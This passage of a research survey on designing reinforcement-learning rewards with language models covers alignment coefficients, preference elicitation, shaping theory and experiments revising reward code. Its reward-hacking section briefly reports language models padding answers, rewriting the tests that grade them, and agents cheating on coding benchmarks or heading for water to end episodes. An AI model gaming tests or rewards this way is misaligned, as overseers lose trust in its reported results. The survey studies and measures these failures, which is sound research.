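The researchers tested the system on simulations of 2,100 mothers, with 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. They used ARMMAN's data for the mothers' features and their behaviour without calls, but generated the effects of calls artificially because real calls were too rare to measure their effects well. With the simulation-based scores, all three rules beat the Decision-Language Model on both the total gain for the two prioritised groups and the result for the worse-off group.

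Prioritising one group can also have effects that the user did not request. In one case, a request to prioritise low-income mothers reduced engagement among highly educated mothers. The user can add a condition that the distribution of engagement across education levels, or any other feature, should not change. The system measures a shift with the earth mover's distance, which multiplies the share of engagement that has to move by the distance it moves. For example, moving 10% of engagement up two education levels would count as 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 if neighbouring levels are one unit apart.

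Verma and colleagues ran the Decision-Language Model and their own Social Choice Language Model with and without this condition, using the utilitarian rule in their own system. The Decision-Language Model received the condition as an extra sentence in its prompt. The Social Choice Language Model also scored it as a separate part of the request.

| System | Gain for prioritised groups | Unintended shift |
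|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | 6.8% | 0.302 |
| Decision-Language Model, with condition | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Social Choice Language Model | 13.1% | 0.316 |
| Social Choice Language Model, with condition | 15.4% | 0.099 |

Adding the sentence to the prompt eliminated the Decision-Language Model's gain and barely reduced the shift. Scoring the condition separately cut the shift by more than two thirds without reducing the prioritised groups' gain. That gain rose from 13.1% to 15.4%, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

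The comparison of shifts somewhat favours the new system, because it chooses rewards using the same distance that the researchers use to grade them. The gains are a fairer test because they use a separate measure, the change in engagement among mothers with the most extreme value of the feature, such as the lowest income.

Fixed formulas score the condition on shifts and another optional condition, that total engagement should stay high, so the language model's interpretation of the request doesn't affect those scores. The user can choose how to trade off the groups in the request, but not how they are defined. A health worker who asked for "technically challenged" mothers and older mothers could choose the egalitarian rule to protect both groups, but Gemini Pro's output would still determine who counts as technically challenged.

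## How closely written rewards match a person's objective

A policy's test score doesn't show whether its reward function matches what the person wants. The first Shadow Hand reward was highest for a hand that stopped just short of its target and stayed there, yet the hand trained on it learned to do the task. A more direct check is to have a person rank recorded rollouts and compare that ranking with the reward function's.

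### Comparing two rankings

Muslimani and colleagues express the result of this check as one number, the trajectory alignment coefficient. It uses Kendall's tau-b, a standard statistic for comparing rankings. The person judges which rollout in each pair is better, while the reward function ranks the pair by return. The coefficient is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y is the number that tie only for the person. The coefficient is 1 when the two rankings match completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

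In the driving example, the reward function ranked crashing on one trip in ten above staying parked. Most people would reverse that pair but agree with the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. When there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + coefficient)/2, so a coefficient of 0.67 means that 83% of pairs are in the right order, and a coefficient of 0 means that half are.

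The table-clearing robot shows how ties work. Suppose its reward function pays 1 for each of ten objects that leaves the table:

| Rollout | Person's rank | Return |
|---|---|---|
| All ten objects reach the kitchen unbroken | 1 | 10 |
| Eight reach the kitchen, two glasses stay on the table | 2 | 8 |
| The robot doesn't move | 3 | 0 |
| The robot sweeps everything onto the floor | 4 | 10 |

The reward function orders the three pairs that don't involve the floor as the person does. It wrongly ranks the floor above both the partial success and doing nothing, and it ties the floor with the complete success. The coefficient is (3 − 2)/√(6 × 5), or about 0.18.

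The coefficient would be 1 without the last rollout, so a high value means little if the rollouts don't include the behaviour that the reward function gets wrong. Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting varied rollouts from agents partly trained on different reward functions. In the food-and-water grid, coefficients from 12 such rollouts correlated strongly with those from 1,200.

The coefficient also ignores differences that come only from shaping with a progress function Φ, provided the rollouts start from the same state.

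However, the coefficient weights every pair of rollouts equally, whereas training optimises for the behaviour with the highest return. Suppose a reward function ranks 499 rollouts exactly as the person would, but puts the person's least favourite rollout above all of them. The coefficient is still 0.99, although a strong enough learning algorithm would learn the worst behaviour.

### Choosing rewards by their agreement

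To test whether the coefficient helps in practice, Muslimani and colleagues gave 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions for the food-and-water grid and asked them to choose the one in each pair that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 rollouts. Without the coefficient, participants chose the reward function that trained better policies 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. With it, they did so 93% of the time, or 95% when they also saw a plot of the two rankings. They also rated their workload lower, at 1.96 instead of 3.19 on a seven-point scale.

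The expert's ranking came from the task's own measure, the number of steps without hunger, which was also used to compare the policies. The study therefore shows that reward functions that agree with a measure tend to produce policies that score well on it. It doesn't test whether a real expert could produce an equally reliable ranking.

In the Gran Turismo experiment, Ma and colleagues used the coefficient to save training time. A language model wrote ten reward functions per round, and the system trained agents with only the five that agreed best with GPT-4.1's earlier choices between drivers. The researchers later checked how well the coefficient predicted which of two reward functions would produce the preferred driver. It was clearly better than chance only when it used about 100 choices. The search had collected ten per round for at most four rounds, or 40 in total, so the filter probably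 did little.

### Six hidden objectives

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, used the coefficient to test how well a language model can turn a description of someone's priorities into a reward function. They chose three simulations: setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetes patient, and controlling self-driving cars in highway traffic. For each, they used two reward functions from earlier research to represent what a person might want. They did not give the language model, Google's Gemini 3, the code for these functions.

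| Hidden objective | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Pandemic, with political cost | Critical cases, strict rules, changes to the rules, and tightening the rules while infections are low |
| Pandemic, without political cost | Critical cases, strict rules and changes to the rules |
| Insulin, health | Risk from high or low blood sugar, insulin used, and death |
| Insulin, money | Cost of insulin, cost of emergencies caused by low blood sugar, and death |
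| Traffic, balanced | Closeness to a target speed, safe gaps, smooth driving, and collisions |
| Traffic, speed | Average speed of all vehicles |

In all three conditions, Gemini 3 received a short task description and a list of the quantities it could use. In the first, it received nothing else. In the second, it also received a realistic description of the objective, like one a careful person might write, covering which outcomes to seek, which to avoid and how to trade them off. A language model wrote this description from a summary of the hidden reward function. In the third, Gemini 3 received a detailed description of the hidden code, written by a language model that had seen it and often including exact exchange rates between its terms.

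The researchers then compared each written reward function with the hidden one on 500 rollouts. The table gives the average coefficient over three runs for four of the six objectives:

| Hidden objective | No description | Realistic description | Detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, with political cost | −0.08 | −0.37 | −0.14 |
| Insulin, health | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Insulin, money | −0.20 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
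| Traffic, speed | 0.67 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

For the first two objectives, even the detailed description gave no detectable improvement over no description, because the runs varied so much (the 0.27, for instance, has a standard error of 0.29). A description helped a great deal with the other two. The insulin objective based on money accepts high blood sugar if treating it would cost more than it saves. That is hard to guess from a request to give a patient insulin, but Gemini 3 could follow it once the description explained it. The traffic objective based on speed has only one quantity, so there is nothing to trade off.

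### What the detailed descriptions left out

The two pandemic objectives differ only in the political cost. Without that cost, the coefficient was 0.68 with the realistic description and 0.58 with the detailed one, so Gemini 3 seems to have gotten the political cost wrong.

The hidden code gives a penalty of 10 for tightening the rules by one level when there are no infections, but only 0.1 for each step spent at the strictest level. One such change is therefore penalized as much as spending 100 of the simulation's 192 steps at the strictest level. The penalty for tightening shrinks as infections rise and disappears once 0.5% of the population is infected, critically ill or dead.

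The detailed description gives the exchange rates correctly, but it describes the infection rate only as "negligible or very low" and omits the 0.5% threshold. A reward function with a different threshold could incorrectly score the most heavily penalized events in a rollout, even if all its weights were right.

The health-based insulin objective may have had a similar gap. Its hidden formula puts the lowest risk at about 139 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood and penalises a reading of 70 more than one of 250. Both descriptions mention a target range but don't give these numbers.

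### Learning the weights from choices

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose an alternative called EARS, in which the language model suggests what to measure but doesn't set the weights directly. It works as follows:

1. Two copies of Gemini 3, one in the role of a stakeholder and one in the role of a facilitator, discuss what people might want from the task. They drop anything the simulator can't measure and write a short Python function, called a feature, for each remaining objective.
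2. Gemini 3 estimates the range of each feature's total over a whole rollout.
3. A program makes up outcomes by choosing random totals within these ranges, without running the simulator. It pairs outcomes that differ in at most two features.
4. A person or a language model chooses the better outcome in each pair. The program looks for weights that fit the answers, and selects the next pair where the remaining possibilities disagree most.

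Suppose the features are critical patients and days of lockdown, and in one question a person chooses between 200 patients with 60 days of lockdown and 500 patients with 30 days. Someone who chooses 200 patients accepts 30 more days of lockdown to avoid 300 critical cases, so they consider each case at least as bad as 0.1 days of lockdown.

Another question asks people to choose between 200 patients with 90 days and 300 patients with 30 days. Someone who chooses 300 patients won't accept 60 more days to avoid 100 cases, so one patient counts for at most 0.6 days. The two answers put the weight between 0.1 and 0.6 days per patient, and a further question can narrow that range.

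An earlier method, *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, also relied on users' answers to "what if?" questions, but it needed a learned model of the environment to generate the behaviour. EARS generates only the totals, so it can be used where trial runs would be slow or dangerous, although some of the generated outcomes may be physically impossible.

In the main test of written descriptions, Gemini 3 also made the choices, with a majority vote over three answers to each question. These are the coefficients with the detailed description:

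| Hidden objective | Gemini 3 writes the whole reward function | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, with political cost | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic, without political cost | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin, health | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, money | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, balanced | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, speed | 1.00 | 0.97 |

With the realistic description, the coefficient for the health-based insulin objective rose from 0.27 with direct writing to 0.85 with EARS. Both methods used the same language model and description, so the description contained enough information for a much better reward function than the one Gemini 3 wrote directly. EARS did worse than direct writing on the balanced traffic objective, where the coefficient with a realistic description fell from 0.27 to −0.03.

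Some of the improvement comes from EARS's features, which it designs through a longer discussion. When the researchers replaced those features with the simulator's raw observations, the coefficient for the pandemic objective with a political cost fell from 0.73 to −0.42. In this test, the answers came from the hidden reward function. The researchers did not have Gemini 3 set weights directly on the EARS features, a comparison that would have shown how much the choices contribute.

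### What the test leaves open

No people took part in these experiments. EARS used 1,000 or 2,000 choices in the tests where the hidden reward function supplied the answers. At ten seconds each, 1,000 choices would take a person almost three hours. It also isn't clear how well people can judge outcomes that could never happen.

Those tests also gave EARS some help. A hidden reward function needs simulator data, which a made-up outcome doesn't have, so the researchers fitted a second model to judge outcomes from their features. They fitted it to the same 500 rollouts that they used for grading. The tests with written descriptions didn't need this step.

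Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train policies on the finished reward functions because training in these simulations is expensive. They argue that comparing all 500 rollouts is a strong test because it doesn't depend only on the best behaviour. But those rollouts came from agents trained on the hidden reward function. If a written reward function has a loophole that only a policy trained on it would find, the 500 rollouts may not show anyone exploiting it, just as the first three table-clearing rollouts didn't show plates on the floor.

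### A literal reading of "open"

Learning weights from a language model's choices also assumes that the model understands the goal. *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (Zeng, Mu and Shao, 2024) describes a case where it didn't. In this system, GPT-4 writes a reward function and then ranks rollouts using text summaries of how they ended. The system adjusts the numbers in the reward function until the function ranks the rollouts as GPT-4 does.

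One task description was "open the cabinet drawer". GPT-4 ranked three rollouts in which the robot had started to pull the drawer out:

| GPT-4's rank | How far the drawer was open | Distance from gripper to drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.051 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.065 | 0.65 |

GPT-4 treated "open" as a yes-or-no condition that all three rollouts had met, so it ranked them by how close the gripper was to the drawer and how well the two were aligned. Most people would assume that opening the drawer further is better, which gives the opposite order and a coefficient of −1. If the system adjusted its numbers to match GPT-4's ranking, it would move the reward function away from what the person wanted.

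Adding "as much as possible" to the description helped, and the main experiments used that wording for the drawer. But a person has to notice the ambiguity first. Zeng and colleagues point out that this can be hard, because people fill in the missing part without thinking.

### Naming what matters and weighing it

Language models seem to be better at naming relevant features than at weighing them as the person would. Zeng and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence because their system kept the features fixed and changed only the numbers in the reward function. Policies trained with GPT-4's original numbers almost never picked up a cube or inserted a peg, but policies trained with the adjusted numbers performed nearly as well as those trained on expert-written rewards.

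When success stayed low, the system also asked GPT-4 which numbers to change, but it used only the direction of each suggestion and calculated the size of the change. Zeng and colleagues also mention a case from *Language to Rewards* in which the language model set a robot's torso height to 0.3 metres and, when asked why, replied that "the specific value here is arbitrary".

The results don't show that a person would choose the adjusted weights. The system kept changing the weights during training, emphasising first the approach, then the grasp and then the goal. A policy trained only on the final weights may not do as well, so part of the improvement comes from learning the steps in a useful order.

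The racing rewards in the Gran Turismo experiment show a similar pattern. The language model chose much the same components each time, and the reward functions differed mostly in their weights. When Ma and colleagues took one of the best reward functions and adjusted the weights in all the others to match it as closely as possible, the average correlation with it rose to nearly 1.

People also find it difficult to weight features. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners eight ready-made features for landing a simulated spacecraft and asked them to set the weights to match an expert's preferences. Policies trained on the resulting reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time when participants saw the coefficient after each change, and 20% of the time when they didn't. The groups had only six and five people, so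 both figures are uncertain. Even with the coefficient, participants changed the weights an average of 44 times.

Before language models, researchers often divided the work of matching a reward to a person's objective. According to *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), engineers designed the features by hand and an algorithm learned the weights from people's choices between rollouts. EARS keeps this division but has a language model design the features. Engineers had found that part hard, so it may be where language models are most useful.

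Choosing what a reward function measures and setting its weights aren't fully separate tasks. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, recommend asking why each goal matters before choosing what to measure. A driver may want to avoid both traffic and roadworks, but only to save time. A reward function with penalties for traffic, roadworks and journey time could count the same delay three times, even if each weight looked reasonable on its own. Shi and Knox therefore remove redundant features before using "would you rather" questions to set the weights. They prove that the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of features, but they don't test the process with people.

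Some evidence also goes against the pattern. In the pandemic simulation, Gemini 3 had the correct exchange rates and still wrote a poor reward function, probably because it didn't know the threshold. For the money-based insulin objective, Gemini 3 balanced the costs well without any learned weights. The drawer ranking went wrong because GPT-4 misread the goal, and Gemini Pro picked some of the wrong features when it wrote a reward for "technically challenged" mothers.

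The racing rewards are also mixed evidence. They still differed clearly from the expert-designed reward function after Ma and colleagues adjusted their weights to match it as closely as possible, so the language model and the experts had chosen different things to measure. But similarity to the expert's reward function had almost no relation to how well the drivers raced (a correlation of −0.18 with finishing position), and some of the language model's reward functions produced faster drivers than the expert's.

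## How reward code goes wrong in training

A reward function can fail in three ways. The writer may misread the task, as GPT-4 did when it treated a barely open drawer as "open". The writer may understand the task but write code that does something else, as with Eureka's reward function for turning an object, which rewarded the hand for keeping its fingers away. Or the code may look right but contain a loophole that the agent learns to exploit during training. For example, if the table-clearing robot is rewarded each time it lifts an object off the table, it will collect more reward by repeatedly putting back and lifting the same fork than by finishing the job.

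Misreadings, coding errors and loopholes call for different checks. Only someone who knows what the person wants can recognise a misreading of the request. A reader or a quick test can often find a coding error before training starts. A loophole may stay hidden until a policy has trained for long enough to find it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns high reward without achieving the intended objective, whichever fault made that possible. A policy can also learn the wrong goal when the reward code has no fault.

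### One attempt and several revisions

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, looked for such faults in 13 simulated tasks. Nine are MiniGrid puzzles, in which an agent moves around a grid and the environment rewards it only for finishing. The other four involve simulated robot arms and running robots. In the puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code that adds shaping to the environment's own reward. The researchers compared two procedures, mostly with ten runs per task and a newly written reward for each run:

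- **One attempt:** Haiku writes the reward once, and a policy trains on it for 3,000 episodes.
- **Revision:** A policy first trains for 500 episodes. Haiku receives its own code, the success rate, the average reward and warnings about likely faults, and rewrites the code. After up to three such rounds, a new policy trains for 3,000 episodes.

These are the success rates over the last 100 episodes for six of the puzzles:

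| Task | No shaping | One attempt | Revision | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which it almost never does without reward shaping. The average of 58.3% for one attempt is misleading because most policies either mastered the task or hardly learned it. The standard deviation across runs was 47 points, nearly the maximum possible.

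In LavaGap, the agent has to get past lava to reach the goal. It often learns this from the sparse reward alone, and a reward the language model wrote in one attempt lowered its success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%. Runs varied by about 20 points, but with ten runs for each reward, the drop is probably real. Revising the reward recovered only part of the loss. On the three remaining puzzles, no method succeeded more than 8% of the time.

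### What was wrong with the code

When Wang and colleagues read the rewards from the one-attempt procedure, they found two common faults and a rarer one:

- **Reward flooding:** Small rewards at every step add up to more than the reward for finishing.
- **Misuse of the interface:** The code gets the environment's workings wrong. MiniGrid numbers its actions, for example, and 0 means "turn left", but Haiku sometimes mixed up the numbers. It also tried to read information that the environment doesn't provide.
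- **Weak shaping:** The bonuses are too small to guide the agent.

Misuse of the interface is a simple coding error, and better documentation seems to prevent most of it. In a later test with a complete description of the interface, every reward function that the researchers used in training passed automatic checks for invalid actions and undocumented fields.

Flooding is harder to spot because the code runs and each bonus looks sensible. One reward function for DoorKey-8×8 gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, which seems reasonable because the agent has to move to reach the goal. The trained agent walked in circles collecting the bonus and succeeded only about 5% of the time.

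A simplified calculation shows why. Assume that every action is a step forward, the goal is worth 1, γ is 0.99, and the episode has no time limit:

| Behaviour | Bonuses for moving | Goal | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal at step 20 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| Keep moving forever | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent gives up all later bonuses. At that moment they are worth 0.99 × 0.02 / 0.01 = 1.98, almost twice as much as the goal. This holds however close the goal is, and finishing is better only if the bonus is below about 0.01. A real agent also has to turn, and if half its actions were turns, the average bonus would be 0.01 per action and the two behaviours would be about equal. With a time limit, circling would need 90 steps of forward movement in total to overtake finishing at step 20.

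In another DoorKey-8×8 run, revision removed this kind of fault. Haiku's first reward gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for each step spent holding the key. Collecting the last bonus forever would be worth 1, as much as reaching the goal. The policy succeeded 29% of the time in its short training run. Haiku then removed that bonus and rewarded the agent for getting further across the grid, and success rose to 67%. A second revision with larger bonuses reached 78%. The final version dropped the bonuses for exploring and penalised the agent for staying in one place for 60 steps, and its policy reached 99%. That policy also trained for six times as many episodes as the earlier ones, so the code changes may not explain all of the last increase.

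A penalty at every step can teach an agent to end the episode quickly, even by failing. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a game in which the agent loses 1 point at each step and the episode ends when it reaches the goal or falls into water. An agent that wanders for 50 steps loses 50 points, while one that drowns after 5 steps loses only 5. Language models trained on this game learned to head for the water. A larger model learned to reach the goal in one training run but not in others.

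### Shaping that cannot change the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of shaping avoids these problems. Zhang and colleagues used it for their progress rewards, with estimated progress as Φ. In general, the potential Φ can be any function that gives each state a number. At each step, the agent receives the environment's reward R plus

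F = γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

By the theorem, adding F to the reward R does not change which policies are best. No other form of added reward guarantees this in every environment, although a particular bonus may be harmless in a particular task.

To see why it works, call the states that the agent visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted total of the added rewards is

(γ·Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ·(γ·Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²·(γ·Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

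The first bracket adds γ·Φ(s₁) and the second subtracts it, and so on. After T steps, only two terms remain:

γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

As T grows, γ^T shrinks to zero, so if Φ is bounded, the total approaches −Φ(s₀). This limit is the same for every policy, so it doesn't change their ranking.

Potential-based rewards also prevent an agent from gaining reward by going in circles. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist was rewarded for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles instead of reaching it. An agent can collect reward this way if moving closer is rewarded and moving away isn't penalized. With a potential, the agent loses as much reward by moving away as it gained by moving closer. If the potential around a loop goes from 2 to 5 to 3 and back to 2, the undiscounted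 rewards of +3, −2 and −1 add up to zero.

Bahrpeyma points out that with discounting, individual steps around a loop can still earn shaping rewards, but looping can't raise the total. Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the goal, the discount factor is 0.99, and the agent stands still 10 steps away. It receives 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 per step, for a discounted total of 10 if it waits forever. Walking straight to the goal earns the same 10 in shaping rewards, plus the reward for finishing.

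The proof needs one more condition when episodes can end, because the leftover term γ^T·Φ(s_T) doesn't shrink to zero and its size depends on where the agent finished. If Φ were 0.9 for a patch of lava beside the goal, an agent that died there would keep most of that 0.9 as reward. The usual solution is to set Φ to zero in every state that ends the episode.

The rewards in the MiniGrid study don't meet these conditions. A bonus of 0.02 for each step forward can't come from a potential, because the agent gains reward on every lap of a loop. A bonus that the agent can receive only once doesn't accumulate this way, but it can still change which policy is best, for instance by making a detour worthwhile.

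The theorem applies even less to Eureka and Text2Reward. In both, the language model writes the whole reward function instead of adding to an existing one, so there is no separate R whose best policy the theorem could preserve.

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, suggest using a language model's judgements as the potential. The model scores the agent's progress on its current subgoal, and the system rewards changes in the score. Wrong scores should slow learning without changing the best policy. In a test with three states, the best policy stayed the same even with potentials 10 to 20 times as large as the task reward. But the published formula uses the same subgoal in both terms, so the terms no longer cancel when the agent moves to the next one. The test had no subgoals, so it couldn't reveal this problem.

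### How much revision helped

Revision raised success on DoorKey-8×8 from 58.3% to 97.6%, but the two procedures differed in several ways. The revision prompt named common faults, such as flooding, and the policies used up to 4,500 training episodes in total instead of 3,000. Wang and colleagues tested these differences separately:

| Version | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Full revision | 97.6% | 86.7% |
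| Revision with fault names but no specific warnings | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revision with results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| One attempt with 4,500 training episodes | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Best of three separate attempts | 92.3% | 60.1% |

Much of the gain may come from the list of common faults. On KeyCorridor, adding the list to the results raised success by 59 points. The specific warnings added another 16 points, but that increase was not statistically significant. Picking the best of three attempts, without revision, also worked well on DoorKey-8×8.

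In a stricter comparison, the writer had the list of faults and a full description of the interface from the start. Each pair of runs began with the same reward function and differed only in whether the writer then revised it. The researchers used Haiku 4.5 again, along with Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro:

| Writer | Task | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
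| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correcting for six comparisons, but this doesn't show that revision had no effect. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, four of the ten runs improved and six stayed the same. Even when all four changes go in the same direction, the test gives a 12.5% probability that chance alone would produce a difference this large. The correction multiplies this by six, so the result could not have been significant.

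A small search also scored higher than revision with warnings, using the same number of language-model calls and training episodes. In the search, the language model wrote two candidate reward functions, then two revisions of the better one based only on the results, and the best reward function overall was kept. With Haiku as the writer, the search reached 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for revision. These differences could also be due to chance.

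### Bad code or bad luck

A policy can fail because of its reward or because of an unlucky training run. To separate the two, the researchers took five written rewards for each of four tasks and trained a policy on every reward with each of five random seeds. They then estimated how much of the variation in performance came from each source:

| Task | Choice of reward | Training seed | Everything else |
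|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 7% | 30% | 63% |

"Everything else" includes cases where a particular reward happens to work well with a particular seed. The estimates are rough because there are only 25 policies per task. The range for the choice of reward is 66% to 100% on DoorKey-8×8 and 0% to 90% on KeyCorridor.

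If the DoorKey-8×8 estimate is right, one training run there is usually enough to tell a good reward from a bad one. On Hopper, a search that trains once on each candidate, as Eureka does, would often pick a reward because its run was lucky. Better reward code may also be unnecessary on Hopper. With 1,600 episodes and no language model, the standard reward led to an average return of 882, while the original revision procedure reached 525 with the same total number of episodes.

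### The wider study of reward hacking

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) cites an earlier formal definition of reward hacking, under which a reward is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return under the true objective. The flooding reward is hackable by this definition, because switching from reaching the goal at step 20 to circling forever raises its return from 1.19 to 2.00 and lowers the true return from 0.83 to 0.

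Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that stronger training makes reward hacking worse. A reward reduces many things that people care about to one number, so a good result and a clever imitation can get the same score. Early in training, higher scores usually mean better behaviour, but later the policy reaches unusual behaviours for which this no longer holds. The survey's examples for language models range from padding answers to rewriting the tests used to grade them.

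Automatically designed rewards can cause such failures too. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three of 50 rewards found by a search produced models that did far worse than a model trained on the basic rewards alone. One of the three gave the model −1 if the correct answer appeared anywhere in its reasoning and +1 if it didn't. Judging by its name, this reward was meant to stop the model from leaking the answer, but a model that works through a problem step by step will usually write the answer in its reasoning. The model trained with this reward had an accuracy of 5.5%.

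Human-written rewards can have loopholes too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested policies on a benchmark in which a simulated humanoid must walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 policies trained on generated rewards earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but both people who rated the videos judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then hand-wrote movements that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well. A search that uses this benchmark reward as F could therefore select a policy that doesn't walk.

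### What automatic detectors miss

The warnings in the MiniGrid study come from simple rules. One rule flags reward hacking when the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%. This catches the agent that walks in circles, but it can also flag an agent making progress. If a reward gives 0.5 for the key and 0.5 for the door, an agent that has learned both steps but can't yet find the goal would trigger the warning.

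False alarms can do damage because the writer acts on them. When Wang and colleagues removed this rule, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, though each figure comes from only three runs. The mistake was clearer with the running robots, whose tasks have no definition of success. Their recorded success rate was always zero, while the reward could reach about 2,000, so the rule raised an alarm in every round and Haiku kept removing useful parts of the reward. The researchers replaced it with a rule that checks whether returns are falling, which stopped these alarms but didn't clearly improve the policies.

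Shihab and colleagues built a broader system with six detectors. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, it found 81.7% of the cases of reward hacking, and 78.4% of its alarms were correct. But two of the detectors compare the reward with a measure of the true objective, which a person may not have. A third checks for tampering with the reward signal. The other three look for sudden jumps in reward, unusual sequences of actions or implausibly high scores, so they could also flag a policy that has found a better way to do the task.

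Another way to detect cheating is to use tests that the agent hasn't seen. *EvilGenie* (2025) tried this with language models that write code. A model that cheats should pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, but some honest solutions failed the hidden tests and some cheating solutions passed them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) avoids this uncertainty by adding known loopholes to games, so that a program can check whether an agent used one. This method can measure how often agents cheat, but it can't reveal a loophole that nobody has thought of.

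Watching the policy helps only if the fault is visible. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, people's ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated well with the benchmark for simple arm tasks (0.78), but poorly for robots that care for patients (0.36) and for humanoids (0.26). A video doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing on someone's arm, and the speed of a robot with a strange gait is hard to judge. The researchers expect language models that judge videos to have the same trouble, and recommend also giving them measurements such as speed.

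## Correcting the reward with human feedback

A person watching a trained policy can often tell at once that it isn't doing what they meant. Researchers have tried several ways to build that judgement into the reward code. The person can comment on a video, supply a first draft, choose between behaviours, answer questions or demonstrate the task.

### Comments on a video

In *Text2Reward*, the user watches rollouts and sees the learning curve after each training run, but doesn't see the code. The user then writes two short notes, one on what the robot does now and one on what should improve. GPT-4 receives both notes with the old code and rewrites the reward function. Xie and colleagues acted as the user in their own experiments, so the results don't show how well a newcomer would do.

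In one case, the instruction for the Ant, a four-legged robot, was to lie down, but it didn't specify which way up. The robot lay down the wrong way up, and the user commented that the torso "should be top down, not bottom up". GPT-4 then rewrote the reward, and under the next policy the robot lay down as the user wanted.

Stacking one cube on another needed a different kind of correction. The task description already required the gripper to let go, and GPT-4's first reward gave 5 points per step only once cube A was released and resting still on cube B. But the policy learned to keep holding the cube, because holding it in place earned up to 3 points per step, while letting go reduced the reward to at most 1 until the cube stopped moving.

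The user saw this and asked for the robot to release the cube after stacking it. In the revised code, letting go was worth 5 points more per step than holding on, up from 2. GPT-4 also wrote a bonus of 3 for releasing the cube, but the robot can never receive it because that part of the code runs only while the robot is holding the cube. Only the other half of that line, a penalty of 3 for holding on, can take effect.

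The robot now succeeded some of the time. In a second comment, the user asked for a "denser reward to complete the task more stably", wording that someone outside the field would not use. GPT-4 added a bonus for holding the cube until it was in place, and another for moving an empty gripper towards the target.

Xie and colleagues tested two rounds of human feedback on six reward functions that GPT-4 had written, three with a worked example and three without. Success rose from zero to nearly 100% for the rewards written with the example and improved less for the others. Feedback seems to work best when the first draft is already close to correct.

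### Teaching a humanoid to run

Ma and colleagues tested human feedback in Eureka on a humanoid trained to run as fast as possible. A person's comments replaced the training log, and GPT-4 wrote one reward function per round instead of 16.

| Round | What the person objected to | What GPT-4 changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot jumped forward from a squat | Added rewards for alternating legs and an upright torso, and a penalty for leaving the ground |
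| 2 | It walked like a duck, with its torso low | Doubled the reward for an upright torso, penalised a torso height below 1.0 and rewarded height |
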